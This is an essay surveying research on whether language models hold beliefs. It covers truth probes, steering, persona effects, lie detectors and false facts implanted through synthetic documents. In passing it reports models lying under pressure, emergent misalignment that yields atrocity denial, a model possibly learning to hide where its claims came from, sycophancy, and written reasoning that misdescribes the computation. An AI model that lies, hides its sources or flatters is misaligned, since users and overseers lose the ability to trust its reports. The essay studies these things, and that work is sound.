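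Marks and Tegmark's statements allow such a test. For plain statements about cities, truth correlates at 0.85 with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B gives the text. For negated statements the correlation is −0.63, because the model still gives "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe that works on both sets is therefore not just detecting probable text. As a further control, Marks and Tegmark made texts that state no facts and end in either a likely or an unlikely word.

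Some alternatives are much harder to exclude, such as "true and easy to verify online" and "accepted by the scientific community", which Herrmann and Levinstein mention. To distinguish truth from scientific acceptance, a researcher would need truths that scientists reject, and she usually cannot identify any. She can only use statements whose truth is settled, and most of these are also easy to look up.

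A network that only predicts text may keep track of truth because doing so improves its predictions. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a tiny one-layer network on text in which true statements tended to occur with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. The network memorised individual facts within a few training steps. Much later, it began to separate true statements from false ones, which helped it predict what came next. Real text may have the same effect, since a writer who has made one mistake is more likely to make another. But this means that truth probes may be detecting whether a passage comes from a reliable writer, rather than whether a statement is true. Testing a probe on a single mistake in an otherwise reliable encyclopedia could help to tell the two apart.

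### Criteria for a representation

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three criteria in 2023 for when activations represent a property, such as whether a noun is plural. The activations must carry *information* about the property. The model must *use* this information to perform its task, so it isn't enough that a probe can find it. And it must be possible for the activations to *misrepresent* the property, which excludes states that can't be wrong, such as the rings of a tree. The first two criteria adopt the information and use principles from theories of content.

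Yetman objects that Harding's criteria apply to one task at a time, so we learn less from them about what a state represents in general. Harding requires that a state be able to misrepresent because she thinks misrepresentation should explain failure, as representation should explain success. Yetman thinks neither explains anything by itself. Yetman may be right about explanation, but a state that could not be wrong would not represent anything as being the case.

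Herrmann and Levinstein consider it redundant to require that a representation of truth can be wrong, because a tag that marks statements as true can obviously mark the wrong ones. In practice, though, errors are hard to recognise. If a probe gives a true statement a low probability, the model may be wrong about the fact, the probe may have misread the activations, or the activations may represent something other than truth.

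### Criteria for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for calling a truth tag belief-like, and a tag can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

| Criterion | What it requires | What it excludes | What it can leave in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | the tag is mostly right where the model should know the answer | features unrelated to truth | "true and easy to verify online" |
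| Coherence | the tag respects "not", "and" and "or", and stays the same when a sentence is reworded | features of the wording, such as close association | "most Westerners believe this" |
| Uniformity | the same method of reading the tag works for different subjects | a patchwork of separate features for cities, numbers and so on | any other feature common to all the subjects |
| Use | the tag affects what the model writes, as a belief would | information that the model ignores | a feature whose effect only looks like that of a belief |

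The accuracy requirement resembles Davidson's *principle of charity*, according to which an interpreter must begin by assuming that a speaker is right about most obvious things. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, since someone could train a model on lies. They chose accuracy because it is easier to test and better explains a model's success. They require uniformity partly for convenience. They accept that a model that tracked truth differently for each subject would have beliefs in some sense, but nobody could read them systematically.

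Coherence cannot distinguish an assertive state from a supposition. One of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples of a coherent feature is truth in some other possible world. When Tom supposes that the key is in the box, he reasons from it as consistently as Ruth does from her belief. Accuracy excludes false suppositions, but not those that happen to be true. Telling belief from supposition therefore depends mostly on the fourth criterion, and in particular on the phrase "as a belief would". None of the four criteria requires a tag to change when the model gets new evidence, although Michael Smith put this at the centre of his account of belief. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open what we should require of a model's beliefs over time.

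### How an intervention tests use

The Othello experiments by Kenneth Li and colleagues are the clearest example of a test for use. They trained a network on lists of moves, without any picture of the board, and found that altering its activations changed its moves. This change matters because the legal moves in Othello depend on which tiles are already on the board. A player may place a tile only where it traps a straight line of the opponent's tiles between the new tile and one of her own.

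Suppose it is Black's turn, with a black tile on d4 and f4 empty. If the tile between them, on e4, is white, Black may play on f4. If it is black, nothing in this row allows the move. The moves so far have put a black tile on e4, but a researcher changes the network's activations to correspond to a white one. F4 should become more probable if the network uses these activations to choose its move, and its choice should stay the same if it doesn't.

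After such an intervention, the altered state is wrong about the game, and the network's moves go wrong as we would expect if the state represented a white tile on e4, which is good evidence that it has content. The state also works more like a thermostat's reading than its setting, because the network combines it with the other tiles to find a legal move and doesn't act to bring that board about. But if a network only predicts moves, we can't tell whether it takes a tile to be white or merely supposes that it is.

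Marks and Tegmark applied a similar test to truth. They gave a model the text "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and replaced its activations, one position and layer at a time, with those from the same text about Toronto. Replacing certain activations at the end of the Chicago sentence made the model more likely to continue with "TRUE". In other experiments, they changed activations along a truth direction, which made models treat false statements as true and true ones as false.

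These results show that the models used the altered activations, but they don't fully show how. A state that makes a model write "TRUE" could be a report that the statement is true or a command to write that word, like the high voltage in the barn. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine an experiment that would help distinguish the two. A model reads that it is raining and has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone who wants to stay dry. A researcher alters its activations so that "Umbrellas help keep people dry" counts as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, the altered state has combined with other information, as a report would.

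In Othello, researchers know which moves are legal on every board. Working out what a language model should write if it believes something is harder, because that also depends on the model's aims. A model that aimed to deceive people would need true beliefs as much as an honest one, but it would write something different.

### How far a truth direction reaches

Poulis and colleagues tested uniformity and coherence more thoroughly than earlier researchers by training probes at every layer. They scored each probe by how often it ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. This score, the *AUROC*, is 1 for a perfect probe, 0.5 for guessing, and 0 for a probe that ranks every pair backwards.

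In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on plain statements about cities were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 of 32, but they scored close to 0 on negated statements between layers 4 and 10. They began to work on both in the middle layers. Accuracy on plain statements in the early layers therefore shows only that some information is decodable. The later layers provide better evidence for something like truth. At layer 25, a probe trained only on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" scored 0.96 on average on plain, negated and combined statements about cities, although correct sums and true statements about cities have no obvious surface feature in common.

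The probes did much worse on statements that take several steps to check, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on such statements scored 0.82 on them, while one trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57. The difficulty began with lists of three cities. Probes trained on arithmetic with one operation did poorly on two operations and worse on three. The researchers can't rule out that the models stored the answer in a form their probes couldn't detect, or at a different token. The models may also not have worked out the answer. Someone who skims a sentence about five cities may understand it without forming a view about whether it is true.

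Instructions also changed the best direction for a probe. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple statement about cities and "Answer:" after it, the best direction was almost at right angles to the one without these words. With them, probes trained on arithmetic also worked better on the statements about cities. Adding only the question changed the direction little, so the probe may have detected the reply the model was about to give, rather than a judgment the model makes only when asked.

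The researchers did not study what the models wrote or change any activations, so their results show what information the activations contain, not whether the models use it. The agreement between arithmetic and geography makes it less likely that the probes were picking up associations or familiar wording. This is some evidence of content, but it does not show that the models took the statements to be true.

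### Reading a direction and pushing along it

It would be convenient if the direction that best detects truth were also the one the model relies on. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that it usually isn't. They compared a range of directions in three models from different developers, using the formula

*w*_λ ∝ (Σ + *λI*)⁻¹ Δ*μ*

Δ*μ* is the difference between the average activations for true and false answers, as in Marks and Tegmark's probe. Σ describes how activations vary within each group, and *I* is the identity matrix. The formula corrects for this variation when *λ* is small, and when *λ* is very large, the direction is that of Δ*μ*.

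The correction helps with detection but can make steering less effective. A woman can weigh her cat by standing on the scales with it and subtracting her own weight, but losing weight herself wouldn't change what the cat weighs. Similarly, a probe may subtract a feature of the activations unrelated to truth in order to cancel out noise. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction then changes that feature too, which wastes part of the push.

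Sadeghi and Becker measured how well each direction separated true answers from false ones, and how far a push along it shifted a model towards the true answer to a question. They compared pushes that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. The best probes for truthfulness and for a second property, whether a review was positive, had AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.98. But the best probe for truthfulness steered the model only 21% to 64% as much as Δ*μ* did. The best probe for positive reviews steered about as well as Δ*μ*, but directions closer to Δ*μ* did better still. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and property, the best direction for steering was at least as close to Δ*μ* as the best direction for probing. The study covers only three models and only probes calculated from this formula, which may differ from trained probes.

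A very accurate probe may therefore have found a direction that the model hardly uses. If pushing the model's activations along that direction has little effect, the model may still use information about truth, because pushing along another direction may have more effect.

It isn't clear that the effect of Δ*μ* involves a belief either. A push along the direction favoured true answers. If the direction meant "this answer is true", the push should have made the model as likely to accept false answers as true ones. The direction may work more like an instruction to answer truthfully, which would make it a directive state.

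In another experiment, Sadeghi and Becker pushed models along a direction for "unknown". This made a model decline to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often on questions where it gave different wrong answers when asked repeatedly, but only 2 to 5 points more often where it kept giving the same wrong answer. The push rarely changed the answers themselves, and it corrected them no more reliably than a random push did.

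### Signals that disagree

If a model had a single degree of belief in each of its answers, different measures of its confidence should rise and fall together. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) compared four measures in conversations with Qwen2.5-7B about 200 trivia questions: the confidence the model stated, the probability it gave to the words of its answer, the probability that it called its answer true when asked, and the output of a probe. Tran trained the probe on the model's first answers, to predict which were correct, and then left it unchanged. The table shows the average change in each measure after a second message from the user.

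| User's second message | Stated confidence | Probability of the words | Probe | Calls its answer true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Agrees | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Objects and gives a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Objects and gives the right answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

When the user supplied the right answer, the model's accuracy rose from about 59% to 84.5%, yet its stated confidence fell. When the user only asked again and the model repeated a mistake, the probe's output rose by 0.38 on average. It rose even more when the model switched from a wrong answer to the right one, and fell when the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Tran concludes that the probe tracks how firmly the model keeps to an answer, not whether the answer is true.

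The probe could still be detecting a belief, since people also stick to false beliefs. Oddly, its reading rose when the user only repeated the question. Repeating a question gives no evidence for an answer, so if the probe measures a degree of belief, that belief became stronger for no good reason.

The finding also has limited support. It held on questions the probe had not seen in training for Qwen2.5-7B and, less strongly, for Llama-3-8B, but not for four other models. Tran arrived at it by exploring the data after both original hypotheses had failed, and no experiment altered the activations. The disagreement between the measures is better supported, and it shows that they cannot all be measuring one degree of belief, though one of them still might. On this evidence, the probe decodes information that may reflect an assertive state.

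A capable model is right about most simple statements, so its beliefs nearly always match the truth, and true/false labels can't show which of the two a probe detects. A better test needs models known to believe the opposite of what they say. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, made 13 such models and checked their hidden beliefs in the reasoning they wrote out before answering. Two kinds of probe that could detect when ordinary models lied on instruction did much worse on these 13. A method that judged the written reasoning was still fairly accurate, at 82%, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible there.

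## Telling what a model accepts from what it plays or is told

A language model may write "The Earth stands still at the centre of the universe" because a user asked it to play a medieval astronomer, because its prompt contained the claim, or because its developers trained it on documents that assert the claim. A model that accepts this false claim is mistaken, but one that is only playing a part is no more mistaken than Tom was when he supposed that the key was in the empty box. Researchers have therefore kept a false claim fixed, varied how a model comes to state it, and checked whether a truth probe's score for the claim rises, whether the model defends the claim against objections, and whether it relies on the claim in later reasoning.

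People reason from suppositions as well as beliefs, so relying on a claim in reasoning isn't enough to show that someone believes it. A believer should also give way to good evidence, so backing down when challenged doesn't show that the belief was missing. A useful challenge therefore offers only weak evidence against the claim, so that a believer would have little reason to change her mind.

### Honesty and accuracy

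The simplest comparison, which doesn't require access to activations, is between a model's answers with and without a reason to say something false. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison on 1,500 test items. One concerns the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. A "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to misstate such a fact, for example by asking for a press statement that would sound better with a different figure. The researchers also ask about the fact neutrally three times, and add two indirect questions if there are only two possible answers. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. If they conflict, or the model doesn't know, it counts as having "no belief".

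A model lies, on this definition, when its statement under pressure differs from its belief. It is accurate when its belief matches the facts. Suppose the question is whether the poverty rate was above 5%:

| Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | Honest? | Accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| above | above | yes | yes |
| above | below | no | yes |
| below | below | yes | no |
| below | above | no | no |

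A test that only checked whether the statements were true would score the second and third rows the same and give the liar in the fourth full marks. This matters in practice because, across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Ten models from 2025 or earlier lied in 27% to 63% of cases.

Ren and colleagues avoided obviously fictional settings, and prompts containing claims of "new evidence", because these might change a model's belief instead of tempting it to lie. They built an intent to mislead into the scenarios and did not test for it separately. They also define a belief as whatever a model says consistently when it isn't pressured to say something else. This is a thin notion of belief, because a model could be equally consistent in playing a part.

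### Playing Darwin

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested whether playing a part changes more than a model's words. The main model, Llama 3.3 70B, played fifteen historical personas, ten of them real people such as Darwin and five of them typical figures of past eras. For each persona, the researchers collected 120 false claims that the person would probably have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and 120 false claims on similar topics that the person would have rejected. Because both groups are false, a change that mainly affects the first group probably comes from the persona.

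They induced the personas in four ways. Some prompts described the character, and others listed up to 32 biographical facts without naming them. In *persona fine-tuning*, the model trained on 300 answers written in character. In *character training*, it learned first from answers that fitted a written account of the character's outlook, and then from descriptions of itself as that character. Even the descriptive prompt made the model claim the character's identity every time the researchers asked.

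The researchers put the truth probe's raw output, *z*, on a common scale:

*s* = (*z* − *μ*⁻) / (*μ*⁺ − *μ*⁻)

Here *μ*⁻ and *μ*⁺ are the average outputs for ordinary false and true statements, so a typical falsehood scores 0 and a typical truth scores 1. The *lift* is the rise in *s* after training. For the behavioural tests, the researchers made the model begin by stating a false claim. They then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", or asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The table shows the results for Llama.

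| Training | Probe lift | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Persona fine-tuning changed what the model said but hardly changed the probe's scores. After training, claims the person would have believed scored 0.43, compared with 0.86 for truths the person would also have accepted. Most of that 0.43 was there before training, perhaps because the claims sound plausible. When challenged, the model often backed down without leaving its role. Playing a modest Darwin can't fully explain this, because under the same challenge the model defended 65% of the truths that the person would have accepted.

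After character training, the model was much more committed to the character's claims. It also denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. This matters because someone who really had Darwin's beliefs would also lack the beliefs he lacked. The lift of +0.124 is harder to interpret, because Sturgeon and colleagues also report that number as the gap at layer 30 between claims the person would and would not have believed. The gap was +0.201 at layer 56, which is probably the better layer to use, because around layer 30 a probe trained on plain text did no better than chance on text in chat format.

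*Emergent misalignment* occurs when a model trained on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as harmful medical advice, begins to behave badly on unrelated subjects too. After Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama this way, 6% of its answers to open-ended questions were misaligned, compared with none before. The lift of +0.28 was for false claims that denied historical atrocities or endorsed the people who committed them. The persona results concern different claims, such as the one about the aether, so the lifts don't compare the same content. The 56% and 82% in the table also cover a wider set of 390 falsehoods.

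Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that persona fine-tuning points a model to a character it already contains, whereas emergent misalignment partly changes its view of the world. The amount of training doesn't explain the difference, because characters trained with the same amount of data moved the scores less. But the researchers accept that their probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is. Training on bad advice might make the model more likely to write atrocity denial without making the model accept it. The behavioural results don't exclude this, since a model playing a committed villain would also defend the villain's claims. The model defended about 7% of claims with low probe scores and 27% of those with high ones, so the probe scores and the behaviour agree only loosely.

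### Roles taken up in conversation

Prompts had little effect on truth scores in that study, but Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found that a conversation can reverse them. They gave Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" and read its activations as it processed each possible answer. For each set of questions, they calculated a margin:

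*M* = Σ [*φ*(*q*, *a*⁺) − *φ*(*q*, *a*⁻)]

*φ* is the probe's score, *a*⁺ is the factual answer to question *q*, and *a*⁻ is the other answer. A negative margin means the probe rates the wrong answers as more factual.

The margin became negative when a user said it was "opposite day" and the conversation included a few reversed answers. The probe apparently tracked something closer to "the right thing to say here" than to truth. The researchers therefore trained a new probe that included opposite-day examples labelled according to the facts. They then gave Gemma a ready-made conversation in which a model praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. The new probe's margin also became negative on questions about chakras, but stayed roughly the same on general science questions. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious,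 the scores switched back and forth as the model took each side. Science fiction stories changed the scores much less.

Lampinen and colleagues think that the model was playing a role without changing its beliefs. This fits the scripted argument well, because a believer wouldn't change her mind at every turn without new evidence. It is less clear why Sturgeon and colleagues' prompts had so little effect. The difference in where the two studies took their readings is unlikely to be the full explanation. Lampinen and colleagues took theirs at the model's own answer, and Sturgeon and colleagues took theirs at the end of a statement in the user's message, but Sturgeon and colleagues report similar results when the statement was in the model's own message. The studies also used different models and claims. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes the general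 problem that language models readily treat a description of a situation as an invitation to play along. A researcher who changes the context therefore can't easily tell whether she has changed the model's beliefs or only prompted it to play a role.

### Lie detectors and default belief

If a model plays a flat-earther, its activations might still contain the answer it would have given as itself. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) calls that answer the model's *default belief* and defines it as what the ordinary helpful assistant says consistently when it has no incentive to lie. The researchers check it by sampling five answers. On their definition, a model lies whenever it contradicts its default belief, even in character. This is broader than the ordinary sense of lying, which excludes an actor playing a flat-earther. The researchers chose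 it for safety, because a false answer can harm a user whatever the model's reason for giving it.

Von Klinski and colleagues asked three models about 100 questions for each of 15 personas, including a flat-earther, a Ptolemaic astronomer and a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*. They then tested whether probes from earlier research could distinguish the models' true answers as an assistant from their false answers in character. Most of the probes could, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But a probe could succeed at this by detecting the persona in the prompt, so they also ran a test with both answers after the same persona prompt. On Llama, the AUROC of the "Did you lie?" probe from Cooney's study then fell from 0.90 to 0.33, meaning it usually rated the false answer as more honest.

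The probe did almost perfectly in a test where the character privately held a false belief. This counts against the explanation that it had adopted the character's point of view, from which a flat-earther who says the Earth is round is lying. The probe did fail a test of whether it confused truth with obedience. The model had to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets, and the choice was between "(13)", which is true but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is false but follows it. Nearly all the earlier probes scored the obedient falsehoods higher. Confusing truth with obedience doesn't explain everything, though, because on Gemma 4 Cooney's probe passed all the tests for such confusions and still scored only 0.17 with the persona prompt.

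The researchers' own probe scored 0.98 on the fairer test. They had trained it partly on questions where the model was instructed to answer wrongly, so that the obedient answer differed from the true one. Its success suggests that a model often retains information about the true answer while playing someone who denies it. It doesn't show that the probe detects default belief in particular, because the researchers left out every question that the assistant answered wrongly, so the default belief in their data was always true.

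They also criticise Sturgeon and colleagues for putting false statements in the user's message, which leaves it unclear whether the model would have made those statements itself. Their own study avoids this problem by using false answers that the models produced.

### Facts learned from invented documents

Developers can also try to make a model really believe something false. In *synthetic document finetuning*, another model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and papers that treat a false claim as true, and the first model trains on them as it once did on ordinary text. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Believe It or Not* to implant 24 false facts, one at a time, including that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F.

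They measured *belief depth* in three ways. To test *generality*, they gave the model tasks that didn't mention the implanted fact, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. To test *robustness*, they told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find errors in a text containing the fact, or had another model argue against the fact for four turns. Finally, they used probes to test whether the model's *internal representation* of the fact resembled that of a true statement.

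Models trained on the documents usually passed the tests of generality and robustness. Longer reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, made little difference. One model noted in its reasoning that 350°F was common advice and still decided on 450°F. A persuasive prompt also made models use a false fact in related tasks, but they often abandoned the fact under pressure. Editing the weights directly worked poorly throughout.

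Models were more likely to reject a claim they had been trained on if it contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to treat an inverse cube law of gravity as true used the law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when the researchers asked it to criticise a text stating the law.

Standard truth probes usually rated a false fact as true and the real fact as false, both after document training and when the false fact was only in the prompt. If that rating were enough to show belief, the models would have believed almost any claim in a persuasive prompt, but their behaviour under pressure suggests they did not. Slocum and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test on a smaller model, in which they implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones. They then trained probes to separate truths from falsehoods, each time leaving out one subject and testing the probe on it.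 The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, missing only the most plausible ones, such as invented events set after the model's original training.

The researchers point out that a detectable difference need not mean disbelief, because the invented documents were unusual in ways such as using more words that express surprise. But one of these strict probes also relied on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios, so the model may have represented some implanted facts partly as suppositions.

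Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (*Social Priors*, 2026) compared implanted beliefs more systematically. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B, each on one of four sets of documents about people who use AI assistants. The sets described the same tasks and settings but attributed different motives to most users: helping others, exploiting them, pursuing their own legitimate goals, or just finishing the task. They then applied a truth probe trained on the original model, using only statements about cities and translations. In each copy, the probe scored the claims from that copy's own document set highest. The pattern held when they negated the claims.

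Each claim was familiar to one copy and contrary to what the others had read, so its wording alone can't explain why its score differed between copies. Familiarity is harder to rule out, because each copy had read its own world's claims many times. The copies also behaved differently. The one that had read about exploitative users attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, while the others did so for at most 2%. In an investment game, it sent almost nothing to a person with a record of exploiting partners, but about $7 of its $10 to a random device with the same record. This looks more like distrust of people than general caution with money.

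But Kumar and colleagues also found that the copies' forecasts didn't always match their choices. After seeing a generous record, copies that had read about helpful users and copies that had read about exploitative users forecast similar returns from an AI-assistant user, about $15. The first group sent $8.60 and the second sent $3.70.

Implanted beliefs may also fail to influence what a model learns next. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that document training did not protect models from emergent misalignment when they later learned to game their tasks.

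### Premises and false facts in the prompt

A model can use a claim in its prompt either because it relies on the prompt or because it already accepts the claim. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these cases in *Truth-value judgment in language models*. They gave models a premise about an unseen picture, such as "Four children are playing in some water", followed by a hypothesis, "The children are wet". The prompt labelled the premise correct or incorrect. If the model relies on the prompt, the hypothesis should be more probable when the premise is labelled correct. If the model relies only on whether it already accepts the premise, the label should make no difference.

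The results were between these two extremes. One of the better probes, trained on texts with premises, gave hypotheses that followed from their premises an average probability of about 0.51 with no premise and 0.90 when the text called the premise correct. It still gave them 0.81 when the text called the premise incorrect, although learning, for instance, that no children are playing in water gives no reason to think that they are wet. On school science questions, where the model could already represent some answers as true, the corresponding figures were 0.50, 0.92 and 0.60. For probes trained without premises, unrelated sentences or random characters often moved the score about as much as the real premise did.

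Schouten and colleagues also altered the activations for a premise so that the probe scored it as less true. The probabilities of hypotheses that followed from the premise then fell by up to about ten percentage points. What the probe measures therefore seems to affect the model's inferences, but a premise that the model merely supposed could affect them in the same way.

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a model, Qwen3-8B, to treat any claim in a labelled part of its prompt as its own knowledge. They collected about 10,000 false facts, generated documents that assumed each one was true, and trained the model to produce those documents when given the fact. They then tested it on false facts it had not seen in training. In the tests, they counted a response towards the "belief rate" only if it relied on the fact and did not mention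 the prompt as its source.

The original model's belief rate on simple questions was 0.09, because when its answers followed a false fact, they almost always gave the source and so reported the claim without endorsing it. The rate rose to 0.65 after training with 100 facts and 0.86 with 10,000. The trained model's answers included invented supporting details and described the true account as out of date. But it gave in to objections more often than models trained on documents about one particular fact, so it was less committed to the claims.

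Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs of disbelief with a *Jacobian lens*, which estimates the words that an activation makes the model more likely to write. When the original model read a false fact, words such as "false" and "wrong" were prominent in the middle layers. In the trained model, these words were about as rare for false facts as for true ones. This is better evidence than behaviour alone, but it doesn't rule out supposition. Someone who supposes something doesn't keep thinking it is false, so such words could be absent in that case too.

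In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded the model for following the fact without mentioning the prompt. The belief rate rose again, but they had trained the model on almost the same thing they were measuring. They warn that this makes the measure less trustworthy, since the model may only have learned to hide where it got the claim.

### The model or the character

When Llama plays Darwin and says that the aether carries light, it isn't obvious who, if anyone, believes it. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role Play with Large Language Models*, suggest describing a chatbot as playing a character, so that we can use ordinary words such as "believes" for the character without attributing to the model human qualities it lacks. Shanahan has also described the model as playing a distribution of characters at once, which makes sense because the text so far usually fits more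 than one.

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs", terms that leave open whether the beliefs are genuine. He takes the quasi-agent to be a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than the abstract model or the hardware. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, replies that philosophers will eventually have to decide whether a quasi-belief is a belief. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) separates the believer from the model further than Chalmers does. It argues that a user and one or more models together sustain a conversation from which a character emerges, and that attributing mental states to this character lets us predict the conversation more efficiently. On this view, the same character could continue even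 if a company switched to another model halfway through the conversation.

These views give different descriptions of the argument in which Gemma took both sides. If the believer is tied to the conversation, it seems to have changed its mind at every turn. If characters are the believers, there were two of them, and each was consistent. If only the model can believe things, the argument may have revealed nothing about its beliefs. The third description seems natural for short role-play, since a novelist can write a flat-earther's speeches without believing that the Earth is flat. But it is hard to say what the model believes apart from all its characters. Von Klinski and colleagues' default belief belongs to the assistant, which they also call a persona. Developers train the model to adopt this persona, so its opinions may be the most stable without being what the model itself believes.

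A model needs information about a character's beliefs to write the character's lines, so we can't tell from its activations whether it accepts those beliefs itself. Schouten and colleagues describe work by Zhu and colleagues (2024), who gave models stories in which the main character might be mistaken. Probes could detect both what the character believed and what was actually true. A high score from a truth probe during role-play might therefore reflect either the character's opinion or the model's own, if it has one.

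### Degrees of acceptance

In the examples of Ruth and Tom, a person either takes the key to be in the box or doesn't. The experiments produce numbers, which can be interpreted in more than one way. Schouten and colleagues read a probe's output as a degree of belief. Someone with a credence of 0.25 in rain isn't simply mistaken if it rains, though she would have been closer to the truth with a credence of 0.9.

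An average score of 0.43 for Darwin's false claims could mean that the model has a credence of 0.43 in each of them, or that it fully accepts 43% of them and rejects the rest. To tell these cases apart, we would need the scores for individual claims and some reason to think that the probe's scale matches the model's confidence. A typical truth scores 1 by definition, however confident the model is about it.

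Belief depth is how widely a model uses a claim and how firmly it keeps to it, which is different from how confident the model is. A forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 60% can hold firmly to that estimate and use it in every plan she makes, while someone who has just heard a rumour may feel certain of it and drop it a minute later. Slocum and colleagues' tests could therefore show that a belief is shallow without showing that the model is unsure.

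The model that learned the inverse cube law relies on it in physics problems but rejects it when criticising a text, so it doesn't seem to be half sure of the law. A dispositionalist could say that the model has some of a believer's dispositions but lacks others, and that there is no further fact about whether it believes the law. Someone who thinks of beliefs as stored sentences could say that the model has stored both this law and the correct one, and that the task determines which it uses. On either account, the model is mistaken when it calculates an orbit with the wrong law, even if we can't say that the model as a whole takes that law to be true.

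## Goals and instructions inside a model

Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess loan applications, and an investigator finds that the model's activations represent the proposition that banks often refuse loans to Black applicants. The model may judge that this happens, have it as a goal, or only be supposing it because a user asked what would follow if it were true. The Decoder's *Philosopher David Chalmers*, a news article from March 2026, reports that Chalmers uses a similar case to argue that researchers need to know a system's attitude to a proposition as well as the proposition itself.

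### A log of thoughts

Chalmers proposes a long-term goal for this research, which he calls *thought logging*. A thought logger would take the facts about an AI system, such as its weights, its activations and its surroundings, and produce a running list of its attitudes. His sample log for a system playing chess has four entries:

| Attitude | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | that it wins the game |
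| Judgement, with a credence of 0.8 | that it will win if it moves its queen to f8 |
| Goal | that it moves its queen to f8 |
| Action | it moves its queen to f8 |

The queen's move appears in three of the four entries. In the judgement it follows "if", so the system is not committed to making the move at that point. A probe that detects the move might respond at all three points, and a log of contents alone would not show when the system decided to make it.

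A complete log of a system's attitudes is impossible if the system, like a person, has endlessly many implicit beliefs. Chalmers would accept a log of only the attitudes that are active or especially important. He thinks no existing method can produce even this shorter log.

A probe detects only what researchers have trained it to detect. They can train a truth probe because they know which statements are true, but to train a probe for goals they would need examples in which they already knew the model's goals. Some newer probes detect "Greg" and "Italy" separately and then determine whether the model has combined them into the proposition that Greg lives in Italy. These probes help identify which proposition the model represents, but not whether it represents that proposition as a fact or as a goal.

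With a *sparse autoencoder*, a researcher doesn't have to choose in advance what to look for. This is a small network that rewrites an activation vector *x* as a much longer list of numbers *f*, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds *x* from the list:

*f* = ReLU(*Ax* + *a*),  *x̂* = *Bf* + *b*

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In a common version, training adjusts *A*, *B*, *a* and *b* to minimise

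*L* = |*x* − *x̂*|² + *λ* Σ *fᵢ*

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector, and the second penalises using many entries at once. As a result, each entry often responds to one recognisable thing, and researchers call the entry a *feature*. In 2024 the AI company Anthropic used this method to find about 34 million features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. One became active for text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it. When the researchers amplified this feature, Claude kept talking about the bridge.

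Just under half of the features seemed interpretable, and many of these may correspond to concepts. But a concept, such as "bridge", can't be true or fulfilled. Even a feature that looks like an attitude may not be one. Claude had a feature for sycophancy that was active when it flattered people. But a person can flatter someone without having flattery in mind, so the feature may reflect how Claude was behaving rather than anything it was aiming at.

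A model's written reasoning can misdescribe how the model reached its answer, although it seems more promising because it consists of sentences and often states goals and probabilities. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and then explain how it had done so. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. But when they traced the computation, they found two parallel calculations. One estimated that the sum was near 92, the other worked out that it ended in 5, and together they gave 95.

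### Systems with a list of desires

In some AI systems, nobody has to search for the goals, because programmers put them in a list. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, describe a design based on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of planning. Consider an office robot of this type that has a parcel to deliver and a low battery. It repeats four steps:

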